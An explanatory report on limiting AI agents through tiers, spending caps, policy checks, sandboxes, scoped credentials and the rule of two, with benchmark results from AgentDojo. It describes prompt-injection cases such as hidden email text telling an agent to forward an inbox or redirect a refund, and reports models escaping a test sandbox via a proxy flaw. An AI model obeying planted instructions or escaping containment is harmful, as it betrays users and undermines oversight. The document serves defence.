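The code is still a long way from having that effect. According to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, the 37-page code is meant to guide model development from 2027. Microsoft had not yet used it in training when it published the code. In an interview in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, likened it to a constitution for future models. Training also makes a behaviour more likely but doesn't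 guarantee it. As Hennis (2026) notes in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, the code does not cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, so a business that runs one of them on Microsoft's cloud gets none of its protection.

Microsoft has another document with almost the same name, the *AI Code of Conduct*, which already binds customers as part of the terms for its AI services. It expressly covers applications that take actions autonomously. Customers must put strong technical controls on the inputs and outputs of these applications, including the actions the applications take. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* explains that the company has also revised its internal rules to separate the duties of developers from those of deployers and to take account of agentic capabilities.

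### How the documents compare

The table adds the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, the other detailed government document of 2026 on limiting agents.

| Author and document | Addressed to | What it limits | Who checks | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 paper | Developers, deployers and users | Actions, defaults and unsupervised operation | Nobody outside | Nothing |
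| OWASP, Top 10 | Developers and security teams | Nothing directly; it names threats | Whoever adopts it | Nothing |
| IMDA, framework | Organisations that deploy agents | Tools, data, autonomy and unapproved actions | The organisation itself | Nothing under the framework |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, guidance | Organisations that adopt agents | Mainly access and privileges | The organisation itself | Nothing under the guidance |
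| Microsoft, draft code | Microsoft's own models | Model behaviour | Microsoft | Nothing yet; it is a draft |
| Microsoft, customer terms | Customers of its AI services | Inputs, outputs and actions of their applications | Microsoft, as the other party to the contract | Breach of contract |

Despite their different origins, the frameworks for organisations agree on several controls. OpenAI's paper and Singapore's framework both recommend restricted actions, a responsible person, records of what the agent did, and approval for consequential steps. OWASP's principle of least agency is consistent with this approach. The preference for fixed limits over instructions is clearest in Singapore's framework, perhaps because its contributors had tried both.

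The frameworks differ most in where they place the limit. Singapore's framework puts it in the permissions and software around the model, which the deploying organisation can control. Microsoft's draft would put it in the model itself, which only the developer can control. An organisation such as the shop probably needs both, because it cannot retrain the model and Microsoft does not know its refund policy. If the shop can have only one, it should choose the limit in its own software, because it can test that a blocked payment stays blocked.

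None of these documents specifies exactly which actions a given business should allow and which it should forbid. As with the draft European standards, two shops could both follow Singapore's advice and set very different refund limits, such as €20 and €500.

### The case for voluntary rules

The best argument for voluntary rules is speed. IMDA revised its framework within four months of launching it, while the first harmonised standard for the AI Act arrived about three years after the Commission's original request. Guidance can also name a product and its faulty default settings, and it applies to every agent, including those outside the Act's high-risk class.

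Voluntary rules also carry less of the danger of a premature standard, because the next version can drop a recommendation that turns out badly.

The main objection to voluntary frameworks is that the organisations most in need of advice can ignore it. Much of Singapore's framework consists of measures that organisations "should consider", and a company can consider a measure and then reject it. Safeguards also cost money. A shop that pays staff to approve large refunds has higher costs than a competitor that doesn't, at least until something goes wrong at the competitor.

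This objection is strong, but voluntary rules can become binding. A company that buys an agent can write parts of a framework into the contract, much as Microsoft binds its own customers. A court might also consider published guidance when deciding whether a business took reasonable care, depending on the country and the case. Voluntary rules seem to work best as a step towards such obligations, and by themselves they mostly help organisations that already want to be careful.

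### What is known about uptake and results

There is little direct evidence of how many organisations follow any of these frameworks. Singapore's framework includes fourteen case studies besides OpenClaw, which show that its measures are feasible in companies as different as a bank and a drug maker. But these organisations volunteered, so the case studies are not evidence of what is typical.

The AI Agent Index is a research project that records what developers disclose about their agents. The first edition (Casper, Bailey, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) covered 67 systems. Fewer than 20% had a published formal safety policy, and fewer than 10% reported an external safety evaluation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) covered 30 prominent products in more detail, including chat, browser and business agents. The researchers used public information and wrote to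 the developers. They found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 products and no information on third-party testing for 23.

The two editions chose their systems differently, so the figures do not show a trend. They also measure only what developers disclose, and a developer may test an agent thoroughly without publishing anything. The Index covers developers, while Singapore's framework is mainly for the organisations that deploy agents, whose internal controls are even harder to see. Still, the figures weaken the case for relying on voluntary rules. If nobody outside a company can check its agents, customers cannot reward careful companies, and the others face little pressure from reputation.

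Evidence of reduced harm is weaker still. Companies in Singapore's case studies mostly report efficiency gains. One saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, and another cut a task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. IMDA does not report how many wrong payments, data leaks or deletions occurred before and after a company adopted the framework. A fair test would compare incidents at similar organisations with and without the framework. That would be difficult because careful organisations are more likely to adopt a framework and most incidents stay private.

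Some of the recommended measures are easier to verify than the frameworks as a whole. If an agent has no tool for deleting records and no other route to the database, it can't delete them, and a tester can confirm this in an afternoon. Training, clear responsibilities and risk assessments make up a large part of what the frameworks ask for, and it is much harder to show that any of these prevented an accident.

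## How can an organisation decide what an agent may do?

An organisation can work out its own limits for an agent in six steps, which combine IMDA's advice on risk, the inventory of actions that Nannini and colleagues recommend, and a scoring method that one company has described publicly:

1. List every agent and the person who answers for it.
2. List each action the agent can take, the system it touches and the people it affects.
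3. Score each action for severity, for reversibility and for how feasible it is to have a person review it.
4. Assign the action to a tier: the agent may do it alone, needs approval, or may not do it.
5. Set limits on single actions and on their total.
6. Accept the risk that remains, or reject the use.

### The inventory

The list of agents will probably be incomplete at first, because employees connect agents to company systems without telling anyone. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, warns that refusing requests for agents leads staff to use them secretly. He is deputy head of information security at Anthropic, which sells agents, but the warning is plausible. An organisation that issues every agent's identity from one system can start with that system's records, then check its access keys and software subscriptions for other agents.

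Each agent needs an owner who can change it or switch it off. Clinton considers responsibility clear when an agent has its own account for a single job, or when an employee is at the keyboard using it under her own login. It becomes unclear when the agent uses her login in systems she isn't watching. The inventory should therefore record both the agent's owner and whose account it uses.

The organisation can start its list of actions with the agent's tools, but one tool may allow several actions. An "update order" tool might let an agent correct an address, change a price or cancel the order, and these carry very different risks. For an agent that works through a screen and mouse, the organisation can list the applications and accounts the agent can reach.

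Nannini and colleagues ask four questions about each tool: whether it processes personal data, whether it interfaces with a connected product such as a smart meter, whether it publishes or moderates content on a platform, and whether it operates in a regulated sector. Each "yes" points to a body of EU law. They also want the inventory to cover everyone whose rights an action can affect. If a recruitment agent emails a former employer for a reference, the inventory should include both the candidate and the referee.

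A large company can't score every action separately. Nannini and colleagues suggest a hierarchy of domain, process, type of decision and single action. In the shop with the cracked kettle, these would be customer service, complaints, refunds and the €38 refund for the kettle. The shop scores refunds once, and each refund gets that score unless something about it, such as a large amount, justifies a different one.

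### Scoring an action

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells agents for back-office software, scored each type of internal IT request before it let an agent handle any of them. IMDA reports that Dayos considered how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

It is easy to underestimate the severity of an action that only reads data. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model to rate the risk of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents on a scale from 1 to 10. Calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4, higher than the 3.6 average for calls that put bug fixes into live web applications.

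The score also depends on whose losses are counted. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools, lists grading students in bulk as a low-stakes action. But a student could lose a university place because of a wrong grade, and the EU AI Act lists the evaluation of learning outcomes as a high-risk use.

Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the calls irreversible, giving an email to a customer as an example. But nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. Requiring approval for every irreversible action could be more disruptive in other work. A customer-service agent, for example, sends emails and pays refunds all day and would be of little use if each one needed approval. It makes more sense to weigh reversibility together with severity, since a mistaken €15 refund is a small loss even if the shop never gets it back.

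The question about human review can mislead organisations that treat low feasibility as a reason to automate. When an action has severe consequences, is hard to undo and happens too often for anyone to check, it is safer not to let the agent do it at all. IMDA does not give a formula for how Dayos combined its three scores.

None of the three questions covers how likely a mistake is, although IMDA defines risk as a function of both likelihood and impact. Clinton's own four-question review comes closer. It covers what untrusted content the agent reads, what it can do and on whose behalf, how far the damage could spread, and whether the company can see what the agent does. He puts the agent-specific risk near zero if the agent reads nothing that an attacker could have written. That seems too low, because an agent can make a harmful mistake even with trustworthy input.

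Exposure to outsiders is still a good reason to treat the same kind of agent differently. IMDA describes Stability Solutions, a blockchain company that runs 26 internal agents with broad access to company information. The company gave its first agent for the public a separate, curated set of data, and employees vet messages from outsiders before the agent receives them.

### Three tiers at Dayos

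Dayos used its scores to sort IT requests, known as tickets, into three tiers:

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Low severity, fully reversible** | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Act once the user confirms, without an engineer; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| **2. Moderate severity, partly reversible** | 30% | Changes to the list of financial accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
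| **3. High severity, hard to reverse** | 10% | Releasing software into live use, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

In the middle tier, the agent can do useful work without being able to carry out what it proposes. It reads logs, queries the connected systems and writes up a probable cause, so the engineer starts from a diagnosis.

The lowest tier looks riskier than its label suggests. Posing as a locked-out employee is a common way to break in, and although a company can reset the password again, it can't undo what the intruder did with the account in the meantime. The person who requests an action also confirms it, so the confirmation can catch misunderstandings but can't stop an impostor. The distinction between an "access request" in the bottom tier and a "permission modification" in the top tier also needs to be precise, since granting access usually changes someone's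 permissions.

The company's figures are not quite consistent. IMDA reports that 60% of all tickets fall into the fully automated tier, whereas Dayos (2026) announced in June that the agent resolves 60% of the tickets in that tier. If both are right, the agent resolves only 36% of all tickets without an engineer.

Dayos replaced its ticketing system in 45 days, which is decent evidence that a company can introduce tiers quickly. The evidence on safety is weak, because it comes from the company's own account and there was no control group. Dayos also has a product to sell. Within days of the framework's publication, it issued a press release that promoted its platform and called IMDA's voluntary guidance a "government-issued standard" (Dayos, 2026).

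### Levels of agency at MSD

MSD, the drug company known as Merck in the United States and Canada, classifies agents rather than single actions. It has five levels of agency, according to IMDA, based on factors such as an agent's permissions, the data it uses and the degree of human oversight. The level determines how much scrutiny an agent gets before use. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, and those in the middle get an AI impact assessment. Agents at the higher levels go to the company's system architects and, where appropriate, through testing. For the highest levels, MSD was also building software to enforce its policies while agents run, and it did not intend to enable those levels until the software was in place.

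This helps a company with 75,000 employees decide which agents to review closely, because a full review of every meeting summariser would waste time. It doesn't replace tiers for actions, because an agent at a middle level may still have one tool that should be banned.

MSD's second rule is that agents built into other companies' software may, by default, act only within their vendor's platform. An agent in a personnel system could update a holiday record there but could not change the payroll in a different vendor's system. The vendor has presumably tested its agent on its own product, but perhaps nobody has tested it with the payroll system. MSD can also apply the rule without knowing much about how the agent works. However, the rule prevents some useful work, such as setting up a new employee across several systems, and it does not address mistakes within a single platform.

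MSD's story is also the company's own, without a control group.

### An invented example: the refund agent

Suppose a large online retailer gives an agent its refund requests, of which there are 1,000 a day. All the figures in this example are invented. The retailer sorts refunds by amount:

| Refund | Requests per day | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| **Under €50** | 800 | Pay without approval |
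| **€50 to €200** | 150 | Prepare the payment for an employee to approve |
| **Over €200** | 50 | Pass the request to an employee |

A mistake on a small refund costs little, and checking all 800 at two minutes each would take almost 27 hours of staff time a day. The middle group is small enough for people to review, and a mistake there costs more. For the largest refunds, the agent doesn't prepare the payment, so the employee starts without a recommendation that might sway her.

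Nannini and colleagues criticise the simpler rule that all financial actions need approval, because it treats a routine small payment like a large and suspicious one. Under that rule, all 1,000 requests would go to staff, and the retailer would gain little from having an agent.

The small refunds average €15, so the agent normally pays out 800 × €15 = €12,000 a day on its own. But if all 800 requests were just below the €50 threshold, it would pay out nearly €40,000 without breaking a rule. This could happen if customers learned that claims of €49 are not checked, or if a fault made the agent refund the most it could.

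If the 150 customers in the middle group split their claims into parts below €50, the agent would pay up to 150 × €200 = €30,000 more without approval. The retailer therefore also caps the total the agent can pay without approval at €15,000 a day.

### Why single limits need totals

A limit on a single action caps only the loss from that action. The total loss can reach that limit multiplied by the number of actions, and software can act thousands of times a day. In the example, the €50 rule would allow 2,000 claims of €49, which would cost €98,000.

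The cap should sit far enough above normal spending that ordinary variation doesn't trigger it. If the requests arrive independently and the amounts have a standard deviation of €12, the standard deviation of the daily total is √(800 × (15² + 12²)), or about €540. The margin of €3,000 is more than five times that, so chance alone would almost never exhaust it. When the agent reaches the cap, something has probably changed, such as a faulty batch of kettles, a rush of returns after Christmas or an organised fraud, and an employee should find out which. Meanwhile, the remaining requests should go to staff rather than be refused automatically, so that honest customers don't lose out because of someone else's fraud.

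A daily cap won't catch a patient thief. Sixty false claims of €49 add €2,940 to a normal day, which stays just within the €15,000 and comes to €88,200 over 30 days. The retailer needs totals over other units too:

- **Per order.** The threshold applies to all refunds on an order together, so four payments of €49 on one order would need approval.
- **Per customer.** After two automatic refunds in a month, an employee looks at the next request. Fraudsters can open new accounts, so the count should also cover payment cards and delivery addresses.
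- **Per month.** A lower average than the daily cap would allow exposes a small, steady excess.

The same reasoning applies to actions that don't involve money. An agent that needs one customer's record for each request has no reason to read 10,000 records in an hour, even if it is allowed to read any one of them.

IMDA describes a company that uses both kinds of limit. Terminal 3, a data-privacy business in Hong Kong, has an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets thresholds for expense claims and caps the whole bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. If the agent wrongly accepted a hundred claims, each just under its threshold, the cap could still stop the transfer. In such a system, software outside the model has to enforce the total, because the agent may not keep an accurate count.

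### What the scores miss

Scoring actions one at a time gives an organisation little information about what they do together. For example, the retailer's agent might be allowed to correct a delivery address and to send a free replacement for a cheap item. Each permission is harmless and easy to justify on its own, but together they let anyone who gets into a customer's account have goods sent to a different address. Anthropic acknowledges the same limitation in its own ratings, which covered each tool call in isolation and could not be used to reconstruct longer sequences.

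IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means mapping how untrusted material could travel through the organisation's systems. At the retailer, the map might show that the text of a complaint passes into a case summary and then to another agent that orders stock. A score for "write a summary" would not reveal that path. The map can also show how far an accidental error might spread. In IMDA's example, one invented stock figure leads later steps to order far too much or too little.

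Another weakness of scoring is that it can overlook harm to outsiders, because an organisation naturally thinks of its own losses. If the retailer runs a marketplace and charges refunds to its sellers, a €30 mistake is trivial to the retailer, but 200 such mistakes against one small seller cost that seller €6,000. Some harms fall on people who have no dealings with the organisation. IMDA mentions pricing agents at rival companies that might observe one another and settle on higher prices without any instruction to collude. Each price change would score as minor and reversible, yet every customer in the market would pay more.

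When one agent delegates to others, it's even harder to work out who might be affected. Nannini and colleagues point out that the international standard for AI impact assessments, ISO/IEC 42005, has no method for including people affected only by the subordinate agents' actions.

Scores also go out of date, most obviously when an agent connects to a new tool. The simplest remedy is to bar every new tool until someone has scored it. IMDA similarly suggests denying an action by default if no approval policy covers it.

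However, an agent can do something new even when its tools stay the same. Clinton describes an Anthropic agent that helped staff respond to technical incidents. It could read system logs, post messages in the company's Slack chat and draft documents, and the review found that the worst likely outcome was a few mildly sensitive log lines in a restricted channel. In November 2025 the company replaced the underlying model with a newer one and changed nothing else. During an incident soon afterwards, the agent found the cause before any person arrived. It then messaged another agent, which could write code, to ask for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live.

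Nothing went wrong, and Anthropic later made this kind of cooperation a regular practice. But posting a message was a more powerful action than it looked, because a message to another agent can trigger anything that agent can do. An inventory should therefore count any other agents an agent can contact among its tools. Clinton concludes that organisations should limit access and actions without relying on what the current model seems unable to do. He also doubts that a risk register reviewed every quarter can keep up.

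### Accepting or rejecting what remains

Some risk remains after all this. In Clinton's view, people with the authority to accept that risk should decide whether to do so. The developer who built the refund agent usually doesn't have that authority, while the manager whose budget pays for the refunds may.

She needs to compare the wrongful refunds the cap could let through, about €3,000 on a day with normal claims, with the cost of checking 800 more requests by hand. She might accept that risk for a three-month trial, lower the threshold to €30, or decide that fixed rules would be enough without an agent. Whatever she chooses, the record should include her name, her reasons and the changes that would reopen the decision. Dayos, for instance, says it will reconsider some of its barred actions once better safeguards have proved effective in real use.

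A manager can accept a loss that falls on her own company more readily than one that falls on other people. If the agent might wrongly accuse customers of fraud or expose their addresses, her approval doesn't release the company from its duties to them under data protection law. The sellers in the marketplace example haven't agreed to the risk unless their contracts say so. They should at least have a quick way to contest a refund.

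## How can limits on an agent be enforced?

A manager who doesn't want an agent to send email can write "never send email" in its instructions, or she can give it an account without permission to send. The model will usually follow the instruction, but only withholding permission enforces the limit, because the mail server then rejects any attempt, whatever the model outputs.

*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 in episodes that each contained a threat to a written policy. Without the policy in its prompt, the agent made forbidden tool calls in over 98% of the episodes. With the policy in its prompt, it still made them in 13% to 15%. Written instructions are worth having because they prevented most of the violations, but a failure in about one episode in seven is far too many for an agent that pays out money.

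### An email agent that can only read

Suppose an employee has an agent summarise her inbox, and an attacker sends her an email containing a hidden instruction for the agent to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. If the agent has full access to the mailbox, the outcome depends on whether the model follows the instruction.

Her company could remove the "send" tool from the agent's list. That helps, but if the agent can run code and read a file containing the mailbox password, it can write a short script that sends the email without the tool. Putting the limit in the credential itself is much firmer. The mail server issues the agent a read-only token (a string of characters that works as a key) and rejects any attempt to send email with it.

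Even then, the planted text might cause the agent to leave a complaint out of the summary, or to report a false bank account as a supplier's new one. If the agent can open web pages, it can also leak an email by requesting a page on the attacker's site with the email's text in the address. Each way of limiting an agent leaves gaps like these, so organisations need to use several.

### Restricted tools

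The simplest way to enforce limits on an agent is to give it narrower tools, which a developer can often do by splitting one tool into several. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes a team of agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. The team's bank tool has four functions. One agent can call only the function that approves a payment, and another can call only the function that makes it, so an attacker who controls only one of these agents can't pay anyone.

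In the same team, a single agent reads email from suppliers, and its only tool is the inbox. If an email contains an instruction to pay someone, the agent cannot make the payment.

An agent with narrow tools can still misuse them. The approval agent, for example, can approve a false invoice. Narrow tools also matter less once an agent can run arbitrary code, because code can do the work of many tools. A rule that blocks a "delete" command may miss the same deletion inside a script the agent wrote. *ActPlane* (2026) therefore puts the check in the operating system, which a script must go through to access a file.

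### Isolation and network access

A sandbox is an isolated environment where a program can reach only the files and network addresses that someone has opened to it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agents and identity, suggests one for agents that run on an employee's computer. Without a sandbox, such an agent often works under the employee's account and can do whatever the employee can.

The safest network setting is to block every address and then open only the ones the agent needs. The agent that handles refunds for the online retailer needs the order database, the payment system and the courier's tracking service. If the sandbox blocks every other address, the trick of leaking an email through a web request fails. However, an attacker might still use an allowed address. If the agent is allowed to post to a public code-sharing site, for example, an attacker could get it to publish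 customer records there.

Isolation also depends on the software that provides it. Alhindi writes that in July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment through a flaw in its only outside connection, a package proxy used to download software. A sandbox that relies on more code is likely to have more such flaws.

Alhindi proposes using seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines. Its developers have proved mathematically, with proofs checked by machine, that the code meets its specification and keeps programs apart. Each agent and each tool runs in its own compartment and starts with no access to anything. To call a tool, an agent needs a "capability", an unforgeable reference that the kernel checks on every call. The list of capabilities is fixed before the system starts, so someone can examine in advance what the whole team of agents could do.

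This is probably the strongest isolation anyone has tried for agents, but it is still a research prototype. It ran on an emulated processor, and the proofs cover only certain configurations and assume the hardware works correctly. Because the permissions can't change while the system runs, it suits fixed tasks, such as those in an accounts office, better than the varied work of a general assistant.

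Most organisations will use ordinary sandboxes and have to plan for one failing. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary advice from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It starts with technical controls and also recommends verifying and strengthening containment before restarting an agent after an incident.

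### Short-lived credentials

An agent needs some kind of key to use another system, and the quickest solution is to give it a permanent key. NIST lists several problems with permanent keys. Anyone who holds the key can use it, because it doesn't prove who the holder is. It often gives access to far more of a service than the agent needs. People also leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where an intruder or another agent can find them.

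The alternative is a token that covers one service and a few actions, and that expires when the task should be finished. If the refund agent's token lasts ten minutes, a thief who finds it in yesterday's log can't use it. Proof of possession also ties the token to a secret that the agent keeps, so a copied token is useless without that secret. The necessary standards already exist, and NIST (2026) finalised guidelines in September on protecting tokens from misuse.

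Short token lifetimes offer little protection when an attacker is influencing the agent, because the agent holds a valid token when it acts. Even a ten-minute token gives software time to take many actions.

### A policy check outside the model

The layers described so far determine which systems and functions an agent can reach. A policy check examines the details of each tool call, such as the amount and the recipient, then allows the call, holds it for a person to review or refuses it. The check runs as ordinary software between the model and the tools, so text planted to manipulate the model can't change the check's rules.

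For the retailer's refund tool, with the invented thresholds from the refund example, the rule might look like this:

```
When the agent calls refund(order, amount, account):

  total = amount + refunds already paid on this order

  if amount is zero or less                           REFUSE
  if account is not the one that paid for the order   REFUSE
  if total is more than the customer paid             REFUSE
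  if total is more than €200                          REFUSE, pass to staff
  if total is €50 or more                             HOLD for approval
  if today's automatic refunds + amount > €15,000     HOLD for approval
  otherwise                                           ALLOW

Any call that no rule covers                          REFUSE
```

The software applies the first line that matches. The customer with the cracked kettle paid €38 by card, so the agent calls the tool with her order, the amount of €38 and her card. The amount is positive, the card is the one she used, and the total of €38 is no more than she paid and less than €50. The payment would bring the agent's total for the day from €9,400 to €9,438, which is below the cap. No refusal or hold applies, so the payment goes through.

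Suppose the complaint contains hidden text that tells the agent to send the refund to a different account, and the model complies. The second call has the same order and amount. It passes the first line but fails the second, so the payment system never receives it. The model gets an error message and can try again with the right card.

Without the line about zero, a "refund" of minus €5,000 would pass every other test and make room under the daily cap for another €5,000 in refunds. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) recommends hardening such checks against manipulated arguments. The software also has to take the customer's card from the shop's own records. One reason to bar the agent from editing those records is that it could otherwise change the card first and then pass the check.

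### Rules that change with the task

One fixed rule is enough for an agent that only handles refunds. A personal assistant may summarise emails and later book a flight, so fixed rules that permit both tasks will allow more than either task requires.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits an agent's tool calls with rules that a language model writes for each task and updates as the agent works. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do the weekly tasks listed in Alice's email. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The task in it is to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the rules narrow to allow posts only to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox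 to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

The planted text could also fool the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore uses a solver to determine mathematically whether each new set of rules allows any call that the old set did not. A narrower set takes effect immediately, but a wider one needs approval. In tests on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark, 6% of updates needed approval.

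With this method, the approval step becomes the weak point. Progent can send each request to a person, refuse them all or approve them all, but approving them all would give up most of the protection. A person has a better chance of catching malicious requests, but legitimate and malicious requests both arise from text the agent has just read and may look alike.

The CaMeL system separates the plan from the data. According to *ConfGuard* (2026), it derives the steps from the user's request alone and runs them in a restricted interpreter that tracks where each value came from. An email can then supply a date or a name but can't add a step. This should suit requests that the user can spell out in advance, but it fits Alice's email badly because the steps there come from a message.

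Whoever writes the rules can get them wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that a rule that gives consistent answers may be consistently wrong. It suggests testing rules with scenarios written by someone else, and adding small deliberate errors to the rules to see if the tests catch them. *NOMOS* (2026) uses a language model to translate a company's written policy into rules, which a separate program verifies before they go into use. Some companies use a second language model to do the checking itself. The second model can handle vaguer policies, but its results are again probabilistic. In *AgentPolicyForge*, a guard model trained for the job still let through about 8% of the violations.

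### Spending and rate caps

The last line before "allow" in the refund rule is a cap, which works only if the running total is correct. If two calls arrive at the same moment, the software may check both against the old total and let both through, even if together they exceed the cap. To prevent this, it has to reserve the first refund's amount before it checks the next call. If several agents pay refunds, they need to share one running total. A second cap at the bank is a simple safeguard against a fault in the retailer's own software.

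Caps can apply to things other than money. In Alhindi's system, each agent has a fixed budget of processor time, and the tools it calls draw on that budget. A hijacked agent that floods a tool with calls therefore uses up only its own budget. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* also recommends a cap on requests for human approval, since an agent could otherwise overwhelm the approver.

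A cap doesn't distinguish a right payment from a wrong one. It only limits how much can go wrong before someone looks.

### Agent identity and delegated authority

All of these checks must identify which agent is making the call. Often they can't, because people give an agent their own username and password, a practice NIST describes as common.

Suppose an employee shares her login with the refund agent, and a €180 refund goes to a fraudster. The records show her account whether she or the agent issued the refund, so neither she nor the retailer can prove who did. The retailer also can't revoke the agent's access without revoking hers. NIST therefore wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and rights, bound to the person or system that operates it.

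Ana can pass on some of her authority without sharing her password. With OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, she logs in to an authorisation server herself and approves certain rights for the agent. The server gives the agent a token for those rights, and the refund system checks the token on each call. The records can then show that the agent acted on Ana's behalf. Older tokens tend to describe rights broadly, such as "payments", but a newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows much more specific descriptions.

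Identity can also come from the operating system. In Alhindi's design, the kernel attaches a number to every call, and the agent can't alter that number. The bank tool uses it to record who approved a payment and ignores any name in the request. A hijacked agent that poses as another one still appears in the records under its own number.

These methods work less well for consumers. If a customer gives a shopping agent her password, the shop may be unable to tell the two apart. NIST reports early work on credentials that tie an agent to its user's identity, but expects people to keep sharing passwords until a secure method is also easy to use.

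An agent with more access than its user lets her get around her own limits. If a personnel agent can read every salary and answers anyone's questions, an employee who may not see her manager's pay can ask the agent for it. An access check should allow a call only if both the agent and the user have the right to make it. This also prevents an agent from gaining all the rights of a powerful user. For example, an agent that writes a database administrator's weekly report does not need her right to delete customer records.

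### Sub-agents

An agent may hand part of its task to another agent, or start new ones. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South) treats this "recursive delegation" as a separate use case. The usual principle is that each agent should pass on less authority than it has. If the refund agent asks a sub-agent to find out whether a parcel arrived, the sub-agent should get a token only for the courier's tracking service. NIST mentions a specification called Transaction Tokens, which is meant to carry the original authorisation along the chain and reduce it on the way.

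If the refund agent can start ten sub-agents and each gets its own daily cap of €15,000, their combined cap is €150,000 a day. The sub-agents' tokens should also end when the parent's does, because otherwise a sub-agent can keep working after someone has switched the parent off.

Alhindi avoids some of these problems by defining all the agents in advance. Two agents can exchange work only over a link that the developer created, and each can write only to its own side of the link. The coordinating agent can't create new helpers, which makes the team safer but less flexible.

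Official advice on all this is recent. NIST's post on identity drew on the replies to its concept paper, NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), and named five practices to avoid:

- sharing a person's credentials with an agent
- using permanent keys
- granting broad access
- running agents under an employee's local account
- relying too heavily on human approval

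Booth and three co-authors published the promised follow-up on the principles of a durable design in October, as NIST's design tenets for managing agent identity. Shared credentials are probably the first of the five habits to fix, because policy checks and logs are of little use if they attribute the agent's actions to Ana.

### The rule of two

The email agent at the start of this section was dangerous because it combined reading messages from strangers, access to private mail and the ability to send things out. Meta's 2025 rule of two for agents permits any two of these together but not all three. As Alhindi describes it, the rule treats changing data like sending it out, so an agent that can edit records but not send them out may also break it.

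The name comes from a rule in Google's Chromium browser project against combining untrusted input, high privileges and a programming language prone to memory errors in one piece of code. The software developer Simon Willison described a very similar combination for agents, which he called the "lethal trifecta", a few months before Meta did.

In its version, the Spanish data protection authority asks only for further safeguards, rather than a ban, when an agent combines all three. This is more realistic because many useful business agents combine them. The refund agent, for example, reads complaints from strangers, looks up customers' orders and pays out money.

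The retailer could still apply the rule by dividing the work between two agents. The first would read the complaint and fill in a form with an order number and a reason from a fixed list. The second, with access to orders and payments, would see only the form. Hidden text in the complaint could affect what the first agent enters, but it would never reach the second agent.

Dividing work among agents helps only if hidden instructions read by one agent can't reach the others. In Alhindi's accounts team, only one agent can read suppliers' email, so each agent looks safe by itself. But the email agent can pass a hidden instruction to the agent that checks invoices, which can pass it to the coordinator, and both messages are permitted. The rule therefore has to apply to the team as a whole. Alhindi traced how information could flow between agents in the system's specification, found unsafe combinations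 that checking each agent alone would miss, and confirmed them in live runs.

The rule deals only with attackers and does nothing about an agent's own mistakes.

### What the tests have found

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, in which agents carry out tasks in four simulated settings: a bank, an office, Slack and a travel service. Some of the material the agents read contains planted instructions. Researchers count how often the attacker succeeds and how many of the user's tasks the agent completes. *Bounded Agents* (2026) used AgentDojo to test limits on delegated authority, *aiAuthZ* (2026) to test a gateway that checks calls on a separate machine, and *AutoDojo* (2026) to test defences against attacks that adapt to them.

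| Source | What enforced the limit | Test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Progent's rules on tool calls | AgentDojo | 39.9% before, 1.0% after | About the same |
| Shi and colleagues | Progent's rules on tool calls | ASB, another benchmark | 70.3% before, 3.9% after | About the same |
| Alhindi | seL4 capabilities | AgentDojo | 48% before, 7% after | No significant loss |
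| *Bounded Agents* | Limits on delegated authority | AgentDojo | 0% after | Under attack, 58.8% in the bank and 86.7% in the office |
| *aiAuthZ* | Gateway with a strict list of payees | AgentDojo bank, 20 cases per condition | 0% before and after | 100% before, 80% after |
| *AutoDojo* | PIGuard, a filter for planted text | AgentDojo | Under 10% before, 0% after | 89.5% before, 54.4% after |

The rows come from different models and settings, so the table does not rank the systems. The one direct comparison is in *Bounded Agents*, which tested its own system and Progent with the same model. No attack succeeded against either system, and they completed similar numbers of tasks. *ConfGuard* reports that CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo's tasks.

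Deterministic checks on tool calls seem to work well against these attacks and need not add much overhead. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), which builds on earlier rule-based systems such as AgentSpec, found that simple checks before a call can even increase the number of tasks an agent completes, because they stop it from silently corrupting data it needs later. *NOMOS* found the same in one of its settings, and its checks take microseconds.

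The filter performed much worse. It stopped the few attacks that had worked, but the agent also failed more than a third of the tasks it had completed without the filter. *AutoDojo* then varied the attacks automatically, and 8.2% of them succeeded despite the filter. Fixed test sets can therefore make a defence look better than it is, and the strong results for Progent and seL4 also come from fixed sets.

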